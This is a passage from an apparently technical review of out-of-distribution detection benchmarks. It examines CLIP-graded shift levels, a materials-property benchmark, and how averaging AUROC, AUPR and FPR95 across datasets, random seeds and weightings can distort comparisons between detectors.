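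AUPR is misleading here because the bins differ so much in size. On ImageNet-21K, MSP's AUROC falls as covariate shift increases, but its AUPR rises by 7.57 points per level because the high-covariate bins contain fewer OOD images. Long and colleagues advise against using AUPR to compare detectors on these bins.

### Checking CLIP's measurements

Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" and assume that its training data covered everything in the benchmark. They report no comparison with human judgements of how far an image has shifted. They mainly check whether CLIP can still classify an image from each half of its feature vector.

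CLIP classified 70.11% of ImageNet-1K images correctly using the whole vector, 67.49% using the semantic half and 7.31% using the covariate half. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the covariate half still contains information about class, and a new class can raise an image's covariate level. On ImageNet-R, the semantic half did slightly better than the whole vector (66.81% against 64.82%), which suggests that LAID had removed some distracting information about style. The paper doesn't report how well style can be identified from the semantic half.

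Evidence is mixed on whether a different version of CLIP would produce the same grades. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) used CLIP distances to sort whole datasets into near, mid and far groups. Three CLIP encoders ordered the datasets similarly when the distances were between images, with rank correlations of at least 0.83, but distances between images and class descriptions were unstable. The ImageNet-21K grades come from comparing images with images, although $W$ comes from text. The Syn-IS grades come from comparing prompts with images, so they may depend more on the choice of CLIP model. Encoders that order whole datasets similarly may still grade individual images differently.

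*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on images of 560 concepts, including fictional and culturally specific ones. A model was counted as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeded a threshold set separately for that model. Recognition rates on the full set ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%, and OpenAI's own CLIP variants differed by 23 percentage points on the harder subset. Some of this spread may come from the thresholds, and recognising a concept is a different task from measuring distance. Still, the results make it hard to assume that CLIP is a neutral measure of distance.

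In a later paper, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), the IS-OOD researchers Long, Zhang and colleagues still consider the usual definition of semantic shift vague, but now propose defining it through the differences that a classifier's training leads it to detect. Under this definition, how far a viola has shifted depends on both what the classifier learned and how similar the viola is to a violin. They also argue that some existing benchmarks are trivial, while others include OOD images that are practically undetectable.

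### Fifteen ways to divide materials

Semantic shift is harder to define when a model has no classes. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) study this case in *MOOD: Benchmarking Post-Hoc OOD Detection for Materials Property Prediction*, which is unrelated to the MOOD image suite. The models in the paper take a crystal's structure and predict a number, such as its refractive index. A detector could warn researchers that a prediction is unreliable before they spend money on a simulation or experiment.

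The benchmark tests four graph neural networks (ALIGNN, CGCNN, SchNet and DimeNet++) on five prediction tasks. The networks represent a crystal as atoms connected to their neighbours. Fifteen rules each divide a dataset into two groups. Six rules depend on composition, such as whether a material contains oxygen, and nine depend on crystal structure. Under each rule, the larger group becomes ID and the smaller one OOD, and the network trains only on ID materials. After leaving out groups with fewer than 50 materials, Yu and colleagues had 264 combinations of task, network and rule.

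The MOOD materials benchmark tests 15 detectors that score a network's internal features, including kNN, Mahalanobis and a cosine score based on the most similar training material. MSP and energy have no direct equivalent because they need class scores, and the network outputs a single number. Two further methods, called probes, learn to separate ID from OOD using the correct labels. A deployed detector would not have those labels, but the probes help show whether the features contain the information needed to separate the two.

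| Predicted property | Materials | Linear probe AUROC | Mean AUROC of 15 detectors | Cosine AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 4,764 | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus | 10,987 | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 |
| Bulk modulus | 10,987 | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 18,928 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Highest vibration frequency | 1,265 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 |

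Shear modulus measures resistance to a change of shape, and bulk modulus measures resistance to compression. Perovskites are a family of crystals that share a structure.

Over all 264 settings, cosine had the best mean AUROC, at only 0.531. For refractive index and shear modulus, Yu and colleagues blame the detectors, because the probes found a signal that the detectors mostly missed. For the other three tasks, they blame the networks, whose features seemed to contain no usable signal. Their conclusion about the detectors is less secure, because it compares the probe with the average detector. If they had compared it with cosine instead, refractive index and shear modulus would both count as "mixed" by their own criteria.

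The two elasticity tasks differ surprisingly, given that their datasets are the same size and use the same rules. Under the halide rule, ALIGNN's mean error for shear modulus rises from 0.071 on ID materials to 0.266 on OOD materials, but for bulk modulus it goes from 0.060 to 0.059. The paper's explanation is that bulk modulus depends mainly on density and average bond stiffness, which a network can learn without keeping details of composition. That is possible, but it is odd that a network could predict materials on one side of the rule equally well without learning from any of them.

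The splits are also worth checking because two structural rules with identical published definitions can give different results. The "cubic" and "high spacegroup" rules both select symmetry groups 195 to 230. Their ALIGNN errors are the same for bulk modulus, but for shear modulus their OOD errors are 0.119 and 0.081. For at least one task, either the definitions or the data must differ from the description.

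### What counts as semantic shift without classes

The definition based on disjoint class lists doesn't apply to these tasks. All 15 rules change which crystals the network receives, while the physical relationship between a crystal and its properties stays the same, so they all produce covariate shift in the statistical sense.

The definition in IS-OOD, in which semantic features determine the label and covariate features don't, is a closer parallel. A crystal's elements strongly affect its refractive index, so changing them is rather like semantic shift when the task is to predict that index. The same change would be more like covariate shift for a property that depended little on composition. Yu and colleagues don't use these terms, but they similarly distinguish changes that are relevant to a property from changes that aren't.

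An unfamiliar range of outputs is another possible counterpart to a new class. Yu and colleagues also used an earlier study's splits, one of which holds out materials with uncommon property values. The prediction error for refractive index rose from 0.463 to 0.685 on those materials, but the Mahalanobis and kNN detectors scored only 0.502 and 0.509.

The benchmark labels materials as either ID or OOD, but it also contains two measures of the degree of shift. One compares the average chemical composition of the ID and OOD materials. This measure didn't predict how well the linear probe worked, and the highest probe scores occurred where the average compositions were fairly similar. Seven of the eight settings with a probe AUROC above 0.97 used the oxide or halide rule. Some OOD groups may hardly be outliers. In several settings, highly symmetrical crystals held out as OOD were closer to the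 ID average in composition than a random sample of ID crystals was.

The other measure is the increase in prediction error. Among the 153 settings where OOD error exceeded ID error, the fitted line for cosine's AUROC rose by 0.598 for each tenfold increase in the ratio of OOD to ID error, or about 0.18 for each doubling. The line explained 45% of the variation. Calculating this measure requires the true property values of OOD materials, so it can explain a detector's results afterwards but can't predict them for a new material.

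Detector scores with low AUROCs can still help find errors. Using networks from one training run, Yu and colleagues withheld the predictions that a detector scored as most unusual. On average, the eight detectors tested this way closed 14% to 37% of the gap between withholding predictions at random and withholding the worst ones first. This test resembles Averly and Chao's rule of labelling images by whether the model classifies them correctly.

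### How well results transfer between splits

The detectors rank in a similar order on rules based on composition and rules based on structure, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between the two rankings. Cosine is first in both groups, and the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded neighbouring regions of feature space are, is second. But the ranking is a poor guide to practical value, because all the detectors score between 0.495 and 0.515 on the structural rules. Yu and colleagues don't report detector scores for individual rules, so the order could vary within each group.

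Detector performance varies more between networks. Kernel density estimation, which measures how common a material's features are in the training data, is the best detector with ALIGNN (0.539) but scores slightly below chance with SchNet (0.498).

Yu and colleagues provide their splits and the networks' features, so a new detector can be evaluated on exactly the same test. But the oxide rule labels the smaller group in each dataset as OOD, so materials without oxygen are OOD in a dataset where most materials contain it and in-distribution in one where most don't.

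In IS-OOD, an image's level depends on the training dataset, the CLIP model, the matrix $W$ and the points where the scale is divided. Changing any of them can move the image to another bin. Researchers comparing results at "semantic level 5" therefore need to have measured shift in the same way, as well as checking that they used the same files, as they would for SVHN. Under Luo and colleagues' definition, the OOD set depends on the model even when the images are fixed, because each model has its own threshold for what it recognises.

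## What averaging over datasets does to detection scores

A benchmark with ten OOD datasets gives each detector ten AUROCs, and most papers summarise them by the average. If $A_k$ is the AUROC on dataset $k$ and there are $K$ datasets, the suite mean is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k$$

This is one case of a weighted sum:

$$A_w = \sum_k w_k A_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

An unweighted average over $K$ datasets gives each one a weight of $1/K$ and any dataset outside the suite a weight of zero, so choosing the datasets also sets the weights. In the MOOD suite, the three MNIST-like datasets get 30% of the weight and the four scene datasets get 40%.

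Adding a dataset with AUROC $A_{new}$ to a mean $\bar{A}$ over $K$ datasets changes the mean by $(A_{new} - \bar{A})/(K+1)$. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the MOOD detector's mean is 91.29. It would probably score about 99.9 on another set of simple greyscale characters, which would raise the mean to 92.07. That increase is nearly as large as the detector's published improvement over always using the last exit. The last exit's mean would rise by about the same amount, so the comparison within the paper would hardly change, but a comparison with a paper that used other datasets could be badly misleading.

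The suite mean also differs from a single AUROC computed over all the OOD images together. In probability terms, the suite mean picks a dataset at random and then an image from it, while the pooled AUROC picks an image at random from the whole collection. If dataset $k$ has $n_k$ images and every test uses the same ID images, the pooled AUROC is

$$A_{pool} = \frac{\sum_k n_k A_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Places365 supplies 328,500 of the suite's 411,065 images, or 80%, by Lin and colleagues' counts. A pooled AUROC would therefore mostly measure performance on Places365. Weighting the datasets equally at least prevents that. The formula is only approximate for SC-OOD, because the ID images change from test to test.

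### Where a gain of 0.8 points comes from

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, using the PNG rule to choose an exit raised the mean AUROC from 90.48 to 91.29. The table breaks this down by dataset, with changes and shares calculated from the published scores.

| OOD dataset | Change in AUROC | Share of the net gain | Change in FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.76 | 9% | −3.77 |
| K-MNIST | +1.42 | 18% | −6.66 |
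| Fashion-MNIST | +0.68 | 8% | −2.37 |
| LSUN-crop | +0.50 | 6% | −2.71 |
| SVHN | +3.67 | 46% | −16.93 |
| Textures | +0.99 | 12% | +0.91 |
| STL10 | +1.14 | 14% | −0.17 |
| Places365 | +0.65 | 8% | +1.19 |
| iSUN | −0.88 | −11% | +7.03 |
| LSUN-resize | −0.87 | −11% | +7.05 |
| Mean | +0.81 | | −1.64 |

SVHN accounts for nearly half of the gain in AUROC. Another 14% comes from STL10, but nine in ten STL10 images show CIFAR-10 classes, so some users would count that part of the gain as a loss.

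FPR95 depends even more on SVHN. The PNG rule lowers the mean over all ten datasets from 29.99% to 28.34%, but without SVHN the mean rises very slightly, from 29.53% to 29.59%. The ten-dataset means don't show that the rule helps a great deal with SVHN's house numbers and somewhat with simple images, but makes the detector clearly worse on two of the scene datasets.

How the PNG rule compares on mean AUROC also depends on the baseline. The last exit is the natural baseline, but sending every image to the third exit gave a mean AUROC of 92.45, which beats the PNG rule. The second and fourth exits also beat it, with 91.87 and 91.73. The third exit needs about 69 million operations per image, while the PNG rule averages 79 million. However, the PNG rule has the best mean FPR95 of the six options, and nobody could have known before the test that the third exit would have the best mean AUROC.

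### The same scores under other weights

The next table applies several weightings to the same per-dataset AUROCs. Only the first and last rows are published figures, and the others are calculated from those AUROCs.

| Summary | Last exit | Third exit | PNG rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten datasets | 90.48 | 92.45 | 91.29 |
| Mean without STL10 | 93.85 | 95.21 | 94.62 |
| Mean of five families | 85.48 | 88.48 | 86.80 |
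| All images pooled | 87.30 | 91.71 | 87.99 |
| Lowest score (STL10) | 60.17 | 67.57 | 61.31 |

The third row first averages the three MNIST-like datasets and the four scene datasets separately, then gives those two averages the same weight as SVHN, Textures and STL10. This stops near-duplicates from counting several times, but it also doubles STL10's weight from 10% to 20%, which causes most of the fall. Without STL10, the PNG rule's family average is 93.18, only 1.4 points below its ordinary nine-dataset mean.

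So the PNG rule's mean can be 86.8 or 94.6 with the same detector. These choices matter less for the comparison, since the three columns keep the same order in every row, but other choices would change that order. The PNG rule beats the third exit by 99.06 to 97.77 on the five simplest datasets and loses by 83.52 to 87.12 on the other five, so it would come out ahead if the simple datasets had more than about 74% of the weight.

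### Good scores can cancel a failure

The three datasets in SYN, the synthetic suite that Choi and colleagues used, are Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (each value is one of two extremes) and blobs. With the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 as ID, the scores on the individual datasets show that plain Outlier Exposure was an excellent detector with a serious fault. Its mean AUROC of 80.03 makes it look mediocre.

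| SYN dataset | Outlier Exposure, AUROC | Outlier Exposure, FPR95 | Combined method, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.96 | 5.36% | 98.71 |
| Rademacher noise | 99.30 | 1.56% | 97.82 |
| Blobs | 43.84 | 83.89% | 80.41 |
| Mean | 80.03 | 30.27% | 92.31 |

An AUROC of 43.84 is worse than guessing, because a random blob image gets a higher score than a random CIFAR-10 image 56% of the time. Nearly all of the combined method's 12-point gain in mean AUROC comes from detecting blobs better, and it does slightly worse than plain Outlier Exposure on Rademacher noise. The kind of image that Outlier Exposure detects poorly also depends on the training data. It scored 97.39 on blobs when trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and 97.41 when trained on ordinary CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 model scored only 78.72 on Gaussian noise.

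The threshold used for the FPR95 column depends only on the ID images, so it is the same for all three datasets. At that threshold, the detector accepts as ID under 6% of either kind of noise and 84% of the blobs. A user would see the average rate of 30% only if the three kinds of input arrived in equal numbers.

Even a perfect AUROC on every OOD dataset doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen on one will work on another, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. Suppose all ID images score above 0.6, digits score between 0.1 and 0.2, and textures score between 0.50 and 0.55. The AUROC is 1 on both OOD datasets. Someone who sets the threshold at 0.3 after testing only on digits will catch every digit but accept every texture. A threshold of 0.58 would work for both, but someone who tested only on digits would have no reason to choose it.

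### AUPR means mix different proportions

A mean AUPR has a further problem, since each dataset brings its own ratio of ID to OOD images. With long-tailed CIFAR-10 on SC-OOD, the same Outlier Exposure networks had these scores:

| OOD dataset | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 84.39 | 93.88 |
| TinyImageNet | 81.51 | 75.81 |

The AUROCs for Places365 and TinyImageNet differ by less than three points, but the AUPRs differ by 18. Most of the AUPR gap probably comes from the different numbers of OOD images. Choi and colleagues don't give their counts for SC-OOD, but the original benchmark has 35,195 OOD images from Places365 and 8,793 from TinyImageNet, against about 10,000 ID images. The scores are consistent with treating OOD as the positive class. Under that convention, a detector that guessed at random would have an AUPR of about 76 to 78 on Places365 and 44 to 47 on TinyImageNet,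 because its precision would equal the share of OOD images.

Averaging the two AUPRs combines scores with different chance baselines. Testing equal numbers of ID and OOD images would give every dataset the same baseline, but it would mean discarding some images.

### Random seeds and unseen datasets

Many papers report a standard deviation beside the mean, usually from repeating the training with different random seeds. Choi and colleagues also treat these deviations as evidence of reliability. With CIFAR-10 on SC-OOD, their combined method improved the mean AUROC by 1.29 points. They divide this improvement by 0.06, the standard deviation over eight seeds, and get a Z score of 21.5.

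A Z score that large makes it very unlikely that a lucky seed produced the improvement on those six datasets, but it is not evidence that the method would help on others. The improvement ranged from 0.33 points on SVHN to 1.71 on TinyImageNet, a much wider spread than 0.06. The calculation left out SYN, where the combined method did worse than plain Outlier Exposure on two of the three datasets. Its AUROC was 98.87 against 99.52 on Gaussian noise and 98.28 against 99.41 on Rademacher noise.

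A standard result about test sets shows the difference in scale. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, quote Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an error rate measured on a test set $T$ is likely to be from the true rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2|T|}}$$

For 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 1.4 percentage points, but it covers only more images from the same dataset. For the mean over all the datasets a detector might meet, the sample is ten datasets, and the same formula gives 43 points. This second figure isn't a real margin of error, because the bound is loose and nobody draws benchmark datasets at random. It still shows that ten datasets can guarantee little about that mean, however many images each contains.

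Even the variation between seeds can be larger than Choi and colleagues' standard deviations suggest. The standard deviation of the mean AUROC was 0.41 when they trained with Outlier Exposure from scratch and 0.02 when they fine-tuned. For MSP, energy, ReAct and kNN they list a standard deviation of zero because they scored a single network.

In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained whole networks repeatedly and compared seven detectors on each one. With CIFAR-10 as ID, changing the seed barely affected the accuracy of their ResNets (92.73%, with a standard deviation of 0.27). But on SVHN, the AUPR of kNN varied by 44.5 points between the best and worst seeds, and its rank varied from second place to last. The AUPRs of the detectors based on the classifier's outputs varied by only four or five points. Energy, Max-Logit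 and MSP ranked first, second and third by AUPR against CIFAR-100 with every seed.

A 44.5-point swing on one dataset moves a six-dataset mean by 7.4 points, more than the gap between most of the methods that Choi and colleagues compared. Their kNN result, which disagrees with OpenOOD's, could be partly due to the one network they trained.

Other details of training also affected detection. When Szyc and colleagues trained the ResNet on cropped and padded images, energy detected 62% of SVHN images at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10. When they used MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, energy detected under 4%, although the classifier's accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 89.4%. By the same measure, a different method was best on SVHN for each of three variants of the ResNet architecture: Mahalanobis, kNN and a version of the local outlier factor.

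Drawing a different random sample of OOD images from the same dataset barely changed the rankings, so testing on more images from that dataset would do little to show which detector is better. Training more networks and testing on more kinds of data would help.

### When a mean is the right summary

There are still good reasons to report a mean. One number is easy to compare, and ten datasets are a better basis for choosing a detector than one. No method performed best on every pair of datasets that Tajwar and colleagues tested, so a paper that reported a single pair could make almost any of them look good. A fixed list of datasets and a fixed formula make such selective reporting harder. Averaging also reduces the effect of accidents on a single dataset, such as an unlucky seed on SVHN.

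A weighted mean is also what some users need. If a fraction $w_k$ of the unfamiliar inputs in deployment will come from source $k$, then $\sum_k w_k A_k$ is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Replacing $A_k$ with the FPR95 for each source gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector will accept. If a company knows that most unfamiliar inputs to its food classifier are selfies and screenshots, it can estimate the detector's performance by testing on both and weighting the results by how often each arrives.

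Few users know how often each kind of out-of-distribution input will occur, and the MOOD suite's equal weights don't describe any obvious application. A scanner that reads forms might receive many stray characters and no pictures of bedrooms. The weights should also reflect how dangerous it is to miss each kind of input. If some misses are far more dangerous than others, the detector with the lower average error may be the worse choice.

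### Alternatives to a single mean

Per-dataset tables are the simplest remedy, because readers can calculate every other summary from them. But they take up space. Sixteen methods on eleven datasets with three metrics come to 528 numbers for each training set, which may be why Choi and colleagues give per-dataset results for only two of their methods. The rest could go in an appendix or a data file. Readers would still have to decide which detector to choose, but they could look up the scores for a particular kind of input, such as blobs.

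OpenOOD reports separate means for near-OOD and far-OOD data, so high scores on easy digit images can't make up for poor performance on classes similar to the ID ones. Detection scores can still differ quite a lot between datasets within each group. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues provide an example with CIFAR-100 as ID and a vision transformer as the classifier. The table shows the percentage of OOD images detected when the detector wrongly flags 5% of ID images, which is 100 minus FPR95. NNGuide adjusts a classifier's confidence by how similar an image is to its nearest training images. The final column is calculated from the other columns.

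| Detector | Textures | Digits | Letters | Far-OOD mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 74.85 | 19.01 | 24.87 | 39.58 |
| NNGuide | 43.39 | 33.34 | 36.35 | 37.69 |
| kNN | 49.61 | 23.48 | 26.24 | 33.11 |

Mahalanobis has the best far-OOD mean of the eight detectors tested, but its lead comes entirely from Textures. It ranks sixth on digits and fifth on letters.

The worst score over all datasets, $\min_k A_k$, suits a user who can't tolerate failure on any one kind of input. On SYN it is 43.84 for Outlier Exposure and 80.41 for the combined method. But it depends on a single dataset, so one set of bad labels can decide the result. In the MOOD suite with CIFAR-10 as ID, the worst dataset is STL10, where a higher score can mean that the detector flags familiar objects more often. The worst dataset in a benchmark may also be much easier than the hardest input the detector meets in use.

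A detector's average rank is the mean of its positions on the individual datasets, which stops one dataset with large score differences from dominating. Among the five fixed exits and the PNG rule, the average ranks calculated from Lin and colleagues' scores are 2.4 for the third exit, 2.8 for the fourth and 3.0 for the PNG rule. However, a lead of 0.45 points on LSUN-crop counts as much as a deficit of 4 points on Textures. Ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. If only the third exit and the PNG rule were compared, they would tie with five wins each. The third exit leads in the larger group because when the PNG rule loses to it, the rule usually falls behind several other exits too.

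FPR95 avoids one weakness of AUROC by setting a threshold from the ID data, as a user would have to. But it measures performance only at that threshold, which may not be the one a user wants. Average FPR95 also depends on how the datasets are weighted, as the decomposition of the PNG rule's gain shows.

Significance tests assess whether a difference between detectors would survive another split of the data. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues propose DCV-ROOD, a cross-validation method in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. It splits the ID data so that every part contains all the classes, but keeps each OOD class together in one part. A detector that trains on outliers is therefore never tested on OOD classes it was trained on. If the classes form a hierarchy, such as breeds within animals, the method also spreads the broader groups over all the parts to avoid making the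 test too easy by accident.

To check this, they first ran 100 random splits on each of 11 pairs of ID and OOD data, as a reference. They compared the eight detectors two at a time, mostly with the Mann–Whitney test, which works on ranks and doesn't assume bell-shaped results. At the 5% level, 19 of the 28 pairs of detectors differed significantly in the share of OOD images detected. They then ran DCV-ROOD ten times. It found a difference in an average of 9.8 of the ten runs for those 19 pairs, and in an average of 2.0 runs for the other nine. Some of the disagreements with the reference are borderline. For example, DCV-ROOD found a difference between kNN and a detector called Relation in nine runs, while the reference test gave a p-value of 0.059, just above the cutoff.

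This is good evidence that cross-validation can replace 100 repetitions with much less computation, but the results still depend on the chosen datasets. For example, Mahalanobis and NNGuide differ significantly overall, yet NNGuide detects far more digits than Mahalanobis when CIFAR-100 is ID.

Using different OOD classes for training and testing also doesn't stop a detector from learning what the OOD source looks like. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the energy score detected 33% of TinyImageNet images without outlier training and 97% after training on outliers from other TinyImageNet classes. When Urrea-Castaño and colleagues split CIFAR-100 itself into ID and OOD classes, the same kind of training raised detection only from 34% to 36%. Most likely, training on TinyImageNet outliers mainly taught the network to recognise TinyImageNet. Averaging the two results would give an improvement of 33 points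 and hide the difference between a gain of 64 points and a gain of 2.

### What papers report now

Recent papers still lead with averages. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from 2026, introduces FOLD, a detector that measures how sharply a version of the energy function curves around an image's features. Its abstract reports an improvement of 1.63% in average AUROC and a reduction of 2.30% in FPR95, without naming the datasets. The experiments follow OpenOOD's division into near-OOD and far-OOD. Results are averages over three training runs, except on ImageNet-1K, where the paper uses the one pretrained network that OpenOOD provides. The ImageNet results therefore don't show how much the scores would change with another network.

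The paper also uses group averages to support its explanation of why the detector works. It argues that the curvature of the network's loss grows steadily from ID to near-OOD to far-OOD data, and it measures curvature in two ways. For CIFAR-100, the largest curvature in any direction rises from 317 for ID data to 682 for near-OOD data and 2,348 for far-OOD data. The total curvature over all directions rises from about 10,600 to 25,400 and then only to 26,000, and that last increase is smaller than the variation between training runs. Separate figures for the four far-OOD datasets would show whether they all resemble near-OOD data in total curvature, or whether some have much higher values and others much lower.
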